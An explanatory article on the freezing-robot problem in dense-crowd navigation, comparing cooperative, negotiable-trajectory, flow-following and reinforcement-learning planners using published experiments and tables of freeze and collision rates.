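Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing-robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

The growing discs can quickly leave the robot unable to move. Suppose people stand in a regular grid, one per square metre. No point on the floor is more than 0.71 metres from the centre of the nearest person. If each person has a radius of 0.3 metres and the robot 0.35 metres, the robot has at most 6 centimetres of clearance. A robot that travels at walking pace needs 10 centimetres before it may set off, so it cannot start.

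Freezing also has milder forms. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) applies the term to an autonomous vehicle that creeps across an intersection. It cites an experiment in which performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. By this broader definition, the robot that crept against the crowd in Liu and colleagues' simulations also froze.

An obvious remedy is to predict people's movements more narrowly, which made Liu and colleagues' robot at least three times as fast. Narrower predictions require stronger assumptions about people, and the strict guarantee holds as long as those assumptions are true. But the robot was still very slow when moving against the crowd.

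In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that better prediction of individuals can never solve the problem completely. Even with everybody's future path predicted exactly, the planner would have to fit the robot's path between theirs. Each extra person takes up more of the room, so the best remaining route gets worse without limit. Any room eventually fills up, so a more telling example is a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot. They would move apart to let it through, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed sends the robot all the way round them.

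### Expecting people to make room

Trautman therefore predicts the robot's path and other people's paths together. If $z$ is what the sensors have observed and $f_i$ is the path of person $i$ or of the robot, the probability of a combination of paths is

$$p(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n\mid z)\ \propto\ \prod_i p(f_i\mid z)\ \prod_{i<j}\prod_{\tau}\left(1-\alpha\,e^{-d_{ij}(\tau)^2/2h^2}\right).$$

The factors $p(f_i\mid z)$ predict each path separately. The remaining factors make a combination unlikely if any two paths come too close at the same time $\tau$. The distance between the two paths is $d_{ij}$, $h$ sets the distance that counts as too close, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The robot follows its own path from the most probable combination, in which everybody may move aside a little. If somebody keeps walking straight at the robot, the new observations outweigh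 the expectation that they will make room, and the robot goes round them.

Trautman tested this in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. The robot had to cross 6 metres of floor at up to 0.3 metres per second. If it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither the robot nor the person seemed to be avoiding the collision, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
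|---|---|---|
| Expects no cooperation, predicts several possible destinations | 126 | 63% |
| Expects cooperation, predicts one destination | 89 | 28% |
| Expects cooperation, predicts several possible destinations | 108 | 19% |

Expecting people to cooperate helped more than predicting their destinations in detail. The planner that did not expect cooperation often sent the robot along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough. But Trautman, who had developed the cooperative planners, was also the operator who judged each run, and followed the robot closely enough to affect how people behaved. All three planners were consistently unsafe above 0.8 people per square metre.

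A fourth planner was closer to passively safe. It looked half a second ahead, about the time the robot needed to stop, and chose the fastest speed at which the probability of collision was at most 30 per cent. If no speed qualified, the robot stood still. In crowds above 0.55 people per square metre, the robot made almost no progress until people had left. At most densities, the best cooperative planner was about as fast as human drivers using a remote control.

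A planner that relies on people to cooperate loses the strict guarantee, because the robot may enter a gap that is safe only if people widen it, which they will probably do but might not.

### Keeping a stop in reserve

A planner can expect cooperation later in its plan without relying on it for safety. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2023) divides each candidate trajectory into two parts. Throughout the earlier part, the robot must be able to stop before any collision. The later part is "negotiable" and may pass through places where people are currently predicted to be. By starting along the trajectory, the robot shows people where it is heading and gives them time to respond.

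The planner estimates how far each trajectory would make people deviate from their paths, and prefers those that disturb them least. It assumes a person will respond only if the direction of their body and gaze suggests they have probably noticed the robot. It may therefore assume that a person looking at a phone will not move out of the way.

This design can preserve passive safety, but the robot must find a new plan before it reaches the negotiable part or else brake, as RTD-D's vehicles do. The stopping check must also allow for anything people might do, including not cooperating. Zhou and colleagues adopt the principle but do not prove that their planner satisfies it.

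They compared it with six other planners in simulation. The table shows results for four of the seven planners in a dense crowd on open ground. A "freeze" is a stop of more than 3 seconds.

| Planner | Reached goal | Timed out | Collided | Freezes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA, which expects each party to do half the avoiding | 57.5% | 0% | 42.5% | 9 |
| Dynamic window, which samples speeds the robot can reach | 70% | 25% | 5% | 25 |
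| Crowd Planner, which follows the flow of people | 80% | 0% | 20% | 12 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 85% | 5% | 10% | 3 |

The dynamic window planner collided half as often as theirs but froze eight times as often. They cite the version by Seder and Petrović, whose work also keeps an evasive manoeuvre such as braking available. The collision figures include runs in which the robot hit a wall or came within a set safety distance of somebody. They do not record whether the robot was moving, so they are not evidence for or against passive safety.

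Zhou and colleagues then drove a real robot along a path 119 metres long and 3 metres wide between two canteens. In six runs with the main flow, it passed 463 people without a collision or a freeze. In six runs against the flow, it met 1,061 people, froze five times and timed out once, again without a collision. Twelve runs are too few to estimate a collision rate, but they show that a robot using this method can keep moving through a real crowd.

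### Choosing routes with fewer stops

Liu and colleagues' simulated robot was also much faster with the crowd than against it. A planner that looks for people going the robot's way can therefore reduce the number of safety stops without changing the safety check. The strict guarantee still holds, because the proofs of passive safety apply to whichever safe motion the planner chooses.

Two recent planners choose routes in this way, although neither was tested with a proven stopping check. In *Following Is All You Need* (2025), the robot picks a person to follow and switches to somebody else if that person slows down. It travelled 150 metres along a busy campus corridor, with more than 40 encounters and no collisions. In *HiCrowd* (2026), the robot joins the flow of the crowd. Its developers observed no collisions or freezing over 20 trials in a science museum on a holiday. But a supervisor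 had to hold the robot's handle for it to move, and visitors may have made room for the supervisor. Following people helps only when somebody is going roughly where the robot needs to go.

### Learned policies that rarely wait

Policies trained by reinforcement learning have nearly eliminated freezing in some simulations, but have caused more collisions. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, trained a policy for a wheeled service robot and tested it in 30,000 simulated attempts to cross a room 10 metres square. The robot ran out of time in fewer than 0.5 per cent of attempts at every crowd size. It hit somebody in 4.5 per cent of attempts with five pedestrians and in 17.4 per cent with ten.

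Ten people in that room is only 0.1 per square metre, but encounters were frequent because they all walked back and forth through the middle. The reward helps to explain the result, because the policy lost 50 points during training for either a collision or running out of time. These equal penalties did little to encourage waiting when it might make the robot late. The robot also could not reverse, because its sensors face forwards.

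In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) tested a policy in much denser simulated crowds, with up to 21 people in a 3-by-3-metre square. The robot reached the goal in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but only 86 per cent of attempts were free of collisions. ORCA stayed safe in the same tests but froze far more often. Training reduces the policy's penalty for being close to people as the crowd gets denser, so that it does not outweigh progress.

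Neither policy guarantees passive safety. A shield could add the guarantee by stopping the robot before contact, but the robot would then arrive late more often, as Thumm and Althoff's shielded arm did. The published collision rates also combine contacts with a moving robot and contacts with a stationary one. With separate rates for each, and the total time the robot spent at rest, readers could compare these policies directly with a passively safe planner.

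In small tests, a robot can avoid collisions and still make progress. In *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (2026), a real robot drove about 6 metres among six pedestrians who did not cooperate with it, without colliding, freezing or repeatedly stopping and starting. One such run is too few to estimate how often the method would fail.

### How people interpret a stop

Frequent stops also affect the people around the robot. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), some participants interpreted a robot's stop as hesitation and reported more discomfort. Trautman noticed in the dining hall that people could not tell whether a motionless robot was waiting for them or switched off. The best cooperative planner avoided this by setting only the forward speed to zero, so the robot kept turning on the spot as it searched for a path.

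A round robot can turn like this without taking up more space, but a corner or an arm that sticks out can hit somebody. To keep both the signal and the guarantee, a designer must therefore include rotation in the stopping check, or use a light or screen to show that the robot is waiting.

*Beyond Omakase* (2025) considers guide robots for blind people, for whom an unexplained stop is a particular problem. These robots may stop even when a usable path exists, because the safety zones around pedestrians cover it. The paper explores giving the user more control over what the robot does next. The user can choose a different direction or decide to wait without weakening the guarantee, as long as the robot still checks each motion before carrying it out.
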